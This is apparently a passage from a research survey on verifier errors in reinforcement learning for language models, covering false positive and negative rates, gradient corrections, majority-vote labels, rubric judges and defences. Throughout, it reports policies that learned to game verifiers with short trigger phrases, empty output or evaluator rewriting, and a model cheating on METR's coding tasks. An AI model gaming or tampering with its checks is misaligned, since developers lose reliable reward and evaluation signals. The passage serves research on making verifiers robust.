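| Rules | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules with appeals to TinyV | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Rules, appeals and a gradient correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

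Appeals alone improved on the rules for only one of the four models. For all four models, using a language-model judge for every response was worse than using the rules, and it left Llama-3.2-3B below its starting score. This result is consistent with the high false positive rate Cai and colleagues measured for such a judge.

### Why a better verifier can gain so little

At moderate pass rates, the advantage gap is close to its clean size. For a policy that solves 30% of its questions, reducing the FNR from 14% to 4% with the FPR at 2% raises the surviving share of the gap from 87% to 94%, which has about the same effect as raising the learning rate by 8%. In a long run, the policy might reach almost the same accuracy with either verifier.

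Some of the errors also disappear during training as the policy learns the answer format that the rules accept. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English. A test on fixed responses includes many badly formatted answers that the policy would soon stop writing during training.

If false negatives cluster by question, the policy can often learn the same skill from other questions. A verifier that rejects every interval written as an inequality removes some algebra problems from training, but the policy may still learn to solve inequalities from problems with numerical answers. The policy can't do this when the verifier rejects every answer in a domain. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the policy's progress stalled when false negatives covered a whole domain.

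A second checker can also add false positives. Suppose the rules have a false positive rate (FPR) of 0 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 14%, and a second checker with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% reviews every answer they reject. If their errors are independent, the combined FNR falls to 2.8%, but the combined FPR rises to 10%.

| | Rules alone | Rules with second checker |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0% | 10% |
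| FNR | 14% | 2.8% |
| $J$ | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Gap kept at a 30% pass rate | 90% | 83% |
| Gap kept at a 1% pass rate | 93% | 28% |

$J$ rises slightly, but the GRPO signal gets weaker, and much weaker on hard questions. A similar effect may explain why appeals reduced accuracy for three of the models that Cai and colleagues trained, but this is a guess because TinyV's false positive rate is unknown.

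A better verifier should help more in fields where rule-based checking is very poor, such as general science, than in mathematics, because there is much more training signal to recover.

Even a higher measured $J$ doesn't guarantee better training. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2% for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, and 21.6% and 32.4% for an 8-billion-parameter outcome model. AceMath's $J$ was higher, at 0.59 against 0.46. Yet Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% on GSM8K when trained with AceMath and 64.0% with the 8-billion-parameter model, and Qwen3-0.6B also scored higher with the latter. Inaccurate error estimates may partly explain this. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers for their test by changing numbers in correct ones, and a policy's real mistakes may be harder or easier to detect.

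### Correcting the gradient

If a developer knows the error rates, it may be possible to adjust the training algorithm instead of the verifier. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections. Their backward correction replaces each reward with an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

For the verifier with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 14%, the corrected reward is 1.17 for an accepted response and −0.02 for a rejected one. Its average is exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. However, using these rewards in ordinary GRPO changes nothing, because subtracting the group's average removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of $1/J$. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after the point where GRPO would normalise the rewards.

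In Dr. GRPO, the factor of $1/J$ remains. If the error rates are the same for every question, the correction only enlarges the reward's part of the gradient relative to the KL penalty. A developer could do the same by lowering the weight of the penalty and raising the learning rate, without estimating any error rates.

El Mansouri and colleagues report that their version, which also adjusts the standard deviation for GRPO, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points with real reward models. The smaller gains could be chance, because separate runs of the same method seem to differ by several points. They also ran GRPO with the backward correction but without the adjustment, which by their own algebra is identical to GRPO with no correction. But it scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected GRPO with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other.

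Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the FNR. It gives each accepted response a weight equal to the FNR and each rejected one a weight of FNR − 1, which would be 0.14 and −0.86 here. The average weight is 0 for correct responses and $-J$ for incorrect ones, so training pushes the policy away from wrong answers. To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejections to TinyV and count how many it overturns. The estimate assumes that TinyV is right and that the rules never accept a wrong answer.

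With appeals, the forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone in all four models. The reason is less clear, because the weights are the noisy reward minus the constant 1 − FNR, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the gradient. If the errors are random, uncorrected training should already move in the same direction as corrected training. The benefit may come from using a fixed baseline instead of the group's average. For instance, when the verifier rejects every response in a group, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the forward weights push the policy away from all of them.

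Both corrections assume that every response has the same error rates. Cai and colleagues tested a case where this was false: the FPR was 20%, and the FNR was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. Because $J$ was positive for every format, the theory predicts slow improvement without a correction. The decline therefore probably came more from how GRPO handles noisy groups than from a biased gradient.

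Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction and four other modifications of GRPO with half of the labels replaced by the model's own wrong answers. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO, and all five scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean labels. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed even with the true noise rates, and that no one has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

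## When does a model learn to exploit its verifier, and does a larger verifier prevent it?

A policy learns to exploit its verifier when some incorrect output earns reward more reliably than an honest attempt does. Such false positives may be so rare at the start of training that an audit misses them, yet make up nearly all of the policy's output a few hundred steps later. Larger verifiers are harder to fool in some tests and easier in others. In one training run, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to fool a 72-billion-parameter judge with a short stock phrase.

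### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it tends to accept any response with a certain feature, such as a particular phrase, whatever the answer. This feature is a trigger. Let $x$ be the share of responses that contain it, $q$ the probability that the verifier accepts one of them, and $p$ the pass rate of all other responses. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a response with the trigger is:

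$$q - [xq + (1-x)p] = (1-x)(q-p)$$

If training changes the share of each kind of response in proportion to its advantage, the odds $x/(1-x)$ grow exponentially whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. In the table, one response in 1,000 has the trigger at first, and the verifier always accepts these responses even though they are always wrong. The policy solves 30% of questions when it answers without the trigger.

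| Doublings of the odds | Responses with the trigger | Verifier's FPR | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 4% | 32% | 29% |
| 10 | 51% | 59% | 65% | 15% |
| 15 | 97% | 98% | 98% | 1% |

Almost nothing seems to happen during the first third of this process. An audit before training would find an FPR of 0.1% and a J close to 1. Random false positives don't grow this way, because all wrong responses are equally likely to earn a reward, so training doesn't favor any particular one.

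The formula also suggests that the same flaw can be harmless on easy questions and dangerous on hard ones. If the verifier accepts the trigger half the time, using it increases expected reward only while honest attempts succeed less than half the time. A flaw also stays harmless if the policy never produces the trigger, because training then can't reinforce it.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then tested each model on 500 new problems.

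| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

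The 85.6% and 0.6% are the end points of separate runs, so no model fell from one to the other, although Gupta and Joshi describe it as a fall. The plateaus are also less impressive than they look. Without any training, Qwen scored 53.3% when it sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens. Training may have produced much of the rise to 64.3% by narrowing the model's choices in the same way.

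The planted false negatives only delayed learning, because the policy could stop using the format the verifier rejected. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

With the 10% tolerance, the FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and the model stopped improving. Its arithmetic didn't get worse, because an approximately correct answer still requires most of the right calculation. The programming word did more damage because the model also learned to write code-like text and invent the code's output, which replaced the written calculation that had led to correct answers.

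Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. They score a sample of responses with the perfect verifier and average the true advantages $A^*$ over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are more often correct than other responses to the same question. To test whether this value predicts the damage, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training. The table shows four of the runs.

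| Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct work led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. Phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse when common but did almost no harm when rare.

The simple formula doesn't predict that last result, since a phrase that always earns a reward should spread from any starting point. A likely reason is that the policy learns broad habits rather than isolated phrases. Correct responses without the phrase also earn rewards, and the habits they share can displace the phrase before it spreads. The boundary seems narrow, as the two harmful phrases in the table differ only by a factor of two in frequency. But each phrase had a single run of at most 300 steps, so these results don't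 establish an exact threshold.

The other variations fit the formula better. When the verifier accepted the programming word only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word during its run, so the flaw had no effect on it. A run of this size samples 128,000 responses, so a trigger with a one-in-a-million chance per response has only about a 12% chance of appearing at least once.

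A lower false positive rate at the start didn't guarantee a better outcome. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of answers the verifier accepted, so that it allowed only errors above the correct answer or only errors below it, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm. The one-sided range probably taught the models to always overestimate or always underestimate.

The instruction-tuned model was more sensitive to tolerances. It collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in 10,000, where it plateaued. The cascade that Xin audited also uses this smallest tolerance. But long decimal sums make near misses unusually easy, so this result may not carry over to ordinary maths problems.

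The main pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo. But the experiments cover only one arithmetic task, with artificial flaws in the verifier. A real verifier may have many flaws at once, and the developer doesn't know their triggers.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues saw a policy find such a flaw that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a verifier, using about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on answers that the rules had rejected. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with this model as the second stage of their hybrid verifier.

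At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also judged responses to 1,000 training questions. Its rewards agreed with those from the fine-tuned verifier until about step 450, when the fine-tuned verifier's reward rose sharply. GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply, and so did accuracy on the maths benchmarks. The policy had learned to answer with a single character or a long run of meaningless text.

The same thing happened on two other datasets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science. The table shows the best result from each run. The maths columns are averages over six benchmarks, and the science column is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

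| Verifier | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules and the fine-tuned verifier | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

On DeepScaleR, the run still appears to beat rule-based verification, but only because its score comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. A developer who compared only the best checkpoints would miss the collapse.

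The policy didn't exploit general-verifier in any of the three settings, even though general-verifier is also fine-tuned, writes out its reasoning, and has about the same number of parameters. Fine-tuning and written reasoning alone therefore don't explain the exploitation. General-verifier was also more accurate on the answers that the rules had rejected, with a recall of 86%. The policy didn't exploit the original model from which Huang and colleagues made their verifier either.

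Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with the discriminative 3-billion-parameter xVerify as the second stage. The reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run, and the gap didn't grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at step 550, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other DeepScaleR runs. They suggest that a discriminative verifier is safer because it writes no reasoning that a response could influence. This is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data and was twice the size of the verifier that failed, so one successful run doesn't establish that discriminative verifiers are safe in general.

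### Do larger judges resist better?

Huang and colleagues built adversarial answers to 471 problems to compare judges of different sizes. The answers used 13 kinds of content that should never earn a reward, such as gibberish, empty symbols and instructions addressed to the judge. The table shows the share of these answers that untrained judges accepted, averaged over six representative kinds, with the highest share among the six in brackets.

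| Judge family | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6.9% (12.5%) | 4.9% (11.5%) | 3.4% (16.4%) | 4.2% (16.6%) | 0.5% (1.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 32.9% (77.9%) | 30.9% (61.6%) | – | – | 16.4% (37.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 18.4% (25.5%) | 14.9% (42.9%) | 2.4% (4.9%) | 2.3% (7.0%) | – |

Larger verifiers are less vulnerable on average, but their worst case is often no better, and a policy in training needs only one trigger that works. The type of model matters more than its size. The 72-billion-parameter maths model accepted more of these answers on average than the 1.5-billion-parameter general model. The smallest xVerify, with 500 million parameters, accepted at most 0.4% of any of the six kinds, so a small verifier can resist them.

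Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found nearly the opposite trend. They gave judges the question, the reference answer and one of ten responses that contained only punctuation or a phrase that might introduce a solution. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses over five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average | Worst response and dataset |
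|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the error rate rose between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest error rate but was useless as a judge, because its verdicts on ordinary responses barely agreed with people's (a kappa of 0.10). The 72-billion-parameter model's verdicts agreed with people's better than the 7-billion-parameter model's did (0.88 against 0.80), but it was still far easier to fool.

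Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge ignores the response, solves the problem itself, and accepts because its own solution matches the reference answer. This would resemble xFinder, which sometimes supplied an answer that a response didn't contain. Consistent with this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K. That judge was also easiest to fool on GSM8K, the easiest of the three maths datasets. But Llama 3 70B was easiest to fool on AIME, the hardest, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

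The prompt may also explain why the two studies disagree. When Huang and colleagues tested the accuracy of untrained judges, they left the question out of the prompt and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. If they used the same prompt for their adversarial answers, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen would have had little chance to solve the problem itself. The effect of a verifier's size may therefore depend on the prompt.

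Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt is a simple defence in mathematics, but the judge can then miss answers that are equivalent only in context, such as 90° and 0.5π. The defence also helped much less on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the error rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Giving the judge more computation did not reliably reduce errors either. When Zhao and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts, the average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

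Zhao and colleagues discovered these weaknesses while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter judge providing the reward. The model's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of them were the same short phrase, and the judge marked about 90% of the model's outputs correct, although it was ten times the model's size and had the reference answer.

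Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may reject such crude responses. GPT-4o's errors also matter for the earlier experiment, because Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure true performance. If it sometimes accepted the policy's empty answers, the real gap between reward and correctness was larger than they reported.

### Can a weak policy find the flaw?

Huang and colleagues found that the untrained version of their verifier accepted 23.6% of empty-symbol answers and the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5%, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. They suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained verifier, but the same 7-billion-parameter base model did find the flaw in the fine-tuned version. Chance alone may explain the difference. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training collapsed within about 170 steps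 with 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly because the policy had learned to give empty outputs.

Even a weak policy can stumble on an empty output, which takes no skill to produce, but it is less likely to find an exploit that requires several correct steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the policy could rewrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts failed and it went back to solving the tasks, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini was exploiting the evaluator in 99.9% of responses and solving 1.2% of problems. Exploitation emerged most readily when solving the tasks legitimately earned little reward, as the formula would predict.

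Familiarity with an exploit can matter as much as general ability. In a similar coding experiment, two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through RL alone. Six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two of these six models, both Qwen, began using it within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, hardly used it.

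Gupta and Joshi's evidence on more capable models comes from research on logic puzzles whose checker examined only the predicted labels. Models trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. This happened more often with greater reasoning effort and longer training. But a stronger policy also solves more problems correctly, so it gains less from exploiting the verifier. No study has varied only the policy's strength while keeping the verifier and questions fixed, so the net effect of capability on exploitation is unknown.

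Current models can find flaws in sophisticated tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard tool-use software. R&D World reports that the estimate changed with the scoring.

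| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the attempts produced such a wide interval because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The results show that a task score can depend heavily on whether the checker detects an exploit, and the same would be true of a reward in RLVR. Because this was an evaluation, it doesn't show that training on a faulty verifier taught Sol to cheat.

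### From reward-model overoptimisation to verifiers

Researchers knew before RLVR that training can optimise a policy too far against a learned reward. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for this effect, known as overoptimisation, in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their reward models, which stand in for human preferences, gave continuous scores. If a verifier instead gives only 0 or 1, the advantages are all zero once it accepts everything the policy writes, so the reward provides no gradient to move the policy away from the exploit.

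Later work found that policies can overoptimise against models that score reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when it was trained with a process reward model as the reward for whole solutions. In another study, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses, which suggests that the policy had partly learned a style that the reward model favoured.

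Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy reachable by selecting the best of many samples depends on how many correct responses the verifier still accepts when its threshold is strict enough to push the FPR close to zero. With many samples, only the highest scores matter, so tests with a few samples can't predict the limit. They found no theory for exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the one in which J governs random errors.

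### Hardening the judge

The most direct defence is to train the judge on responses it should reject. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them incorrect. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 judges on these fragments and 160,000 ordinary judgements. The average error rate on the ten content-free responses fell to 0.1% for the 7B judge and 0.8% for the 32B judge, with worst cases of 2.9% and 5.4%. Agreement with people on ordinary responses stayed high.

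Most of this improvement came from training on the 160,000 ordinary judgements, not from the added fragments. An existing judge based on the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on those judgements alone had an average error rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model without that training. The fragments mainly reduced the judge's worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. But fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier more vulnerable overall, raising its average over their six kinds of attack from 18.4% to 22.4%.

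Blocking a list of known triggers is unlikely to be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to three known triggers, and GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases as correct on 50% of GSM8K questions. Zhao and colleagues didn't use their hardened judges to train a policy, so the judges' low error rates apply only to triggers that the researchers chose.

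Gupta and Joshi describe a stronger test, in which researchers searched for triggers, fine-tuned a judge to reject them and then used it in GRPO. Over ten seeds, false positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the fine-tuned judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But another search found new triggers that these judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. By the formula, using a trigger with a 31% acceptance rate would still earn more reward on average than trying to solve the question, whenever the policy solves that question less than 31% of the time.

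A developer can also use a trusted verifier on some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used a perfect verifier on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policies learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. This method works only if the developer has a trusted verifier and can run it that often.

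Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during RL, each on a single task or a few models. In one, researchers identified a pattern in the policy's internal activations that accompanied the exploit, and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it. Phi-4-mini's exploitation rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its pass rate on coding problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. In another, a stricter checker for the logic puzzles kept the reward close to true performance, but such a checker has to be designed for each task.

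## What happens when there is no short reference answer to compare with?

Without a reference answer, a developer can reward a policy for agreeing with its own majority vote or for scoring well with a learned judge. Both can work for a while, but rewards often keep rising after the policy has stopped improving. Formal proof checkers avoid this problem only if the formal statement matches what its author meant. In mathematics, a small amount of outside checking recovers much of the lost improvement.

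### Why training moves past short answers

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding final answers took models from poor scores to saturating AIME and HMMT, a similar contest, within a year. But a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and models trained this way often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. Proofs also have no final answer to match, and medical advice and essays have no single correct answer.

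Some questions have a reference answer, but it is a sentence or a paragraph long. One method drops the verifier and rewards the policy according to the probability the policy gives to the words of that reference. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions this score separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for rules. The score still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

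Without any reference answer, the grade depends entirely on a learned verifier, and such verifiers miss a larger share of mistakes when the model being graded is stronger.

### Letting the majority set the label

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the policy's own answers as the reference. They sampled 64 responses to each question, took the most common answer as the label, and rewarded the responses that matched it. At the start of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

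A hypothetical example with similar numbers shows how this can happen. The policy answers 30 questions 16 times each, and the majority is right on 11 of them. On each of the remaining 19, two responses give the same wrong answer and the other 14 give 14 different wrong answers.

| | 11 questions with a correct label | 19 questions with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses rewarded | 62 | 0 |
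| Wrong responses rewarded | 0 | 38 |
| Wrong responses given 0 | 114 | 266 |
| Share of rewards that are right | 100% | 87.5% |

Overall, 442 of the 480 rewards (92%) are correct. A wrong label causes few incorrect rewards here because most wrong answers don't match it and still correctly get 0.

However, many rewarded responses can be wrong even at 92% accuracy. In this example, 38 of the 100 rewarded responses are wrong, and a program that rejected every response would be right 87% of the time. In the real run, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses. Since 8% of all reward decisions were wrong, up to about half of the rewarded responses may have been wrong too.

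Training still raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, and the average over four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%. The model trained on the test questions without their answers. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish responses before reaching the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

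### Why the reward keeps rising

Zuo and colleagues point out that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards because its wrong answers are more scattered. Training removes this advantage. If the wrong majority in the example grows from 2 responses to 8, the share of correct rewards falls from 92% to 68%. If all 16 responses to every question agree, every response earns a reward, and only 37% of the rewards are correct, the same as the share of correct labels.

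He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why training moves in this direction. Let $p$ be the share of responses that give the majority answer and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If the label stays fixed, training pushes this share towards a value $p'$ given by:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A single update moves $p$ only part of that distance, but repeated updates take it towards 1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct.

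He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and scores on three benchmarks fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Tuning the training settings mostly changed when the collapse happened, and even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

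Reward accuracy depended heavily on the starting model. It collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 0.8 for a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. So scattered mistakes may help a weak model at the start, but a model whose majority answer is usually right can train for longer.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. Sampling more responses per question reduces only the second kind of error. In the paper's analysis, the harm from systematically wrong labels need not shrink as the training data grows.

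Small training sets seem to avoid collapse. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. think a model can memorise a few answers without changing how it approaches other problems. They also trained on 32 problems where nearly every majority answer was wrong, and scores on AIME 2024 and another contest still rose. So, as with random rewards, a better benchmark score is weak evidence that majority voting produced good labels.

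Average scores can also hide losses. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Having the policy check its own work can do better than voting when checking is easy. He et al. had small Qwen3 models judge their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must write an arithmetic expression with a given value. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while true performance kept improving. The instruction-tuned model learned with either of two checking prompts, but the base model learned with only one.

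### Judging against a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often use a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge which ones a response meets. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the response explains when to seek urgent care. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows each judge's errors as a share of all its verdicts.

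| Judge | Medicine: credited wrongly | Medicine: refused wrongly | Science: credited wrongly | Science: refused wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls these false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since in each subject they add up to 100% with the share that agrees with the panel. The true rates depend on how many criteria the responses met. If that was 30%, close to what the paper's later results suggest for the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini had a false positive rate of about 15% in medicine and 28% in science, and a false negative rate of about 23% in medicine and 15% in science. In medicine, it would then have been more likely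 to reject a criterion that a response met than to credit one that the response didn't meet, even though it wrongly credited more criteria than it wrongly rejected.

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected.

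| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

This measure can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit anything. For example, the judge might wrongly credit 39 new criteria in every period, while the number the policy really learns to meet falls from 61 to 21 as the easy ones run out. The share of new credits that are wrong would then rise from 39% to 65%. The rewards are better evidence of exploitation. The weak judge's scores rose sharply while the panel's scores for the same responses levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until the end.

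Making the policy larger changed little. With the weak medical judge, about 39% of new credits were wrong at the start for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and in each case that share rose by about 25 percentage points.

The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the strong judge still made every kind of mistake the weak one did. In 36% of the cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it read something into the response that wasn't there, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or the right general topic.

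The policy's own probabilities were useful for detecting when the panel's scores peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This gap correlated closely with the panel's scores, at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's reward, by contrast, was still rising at or near the end of training.

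### When the rubric is at fault

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse response if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they compared the two without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

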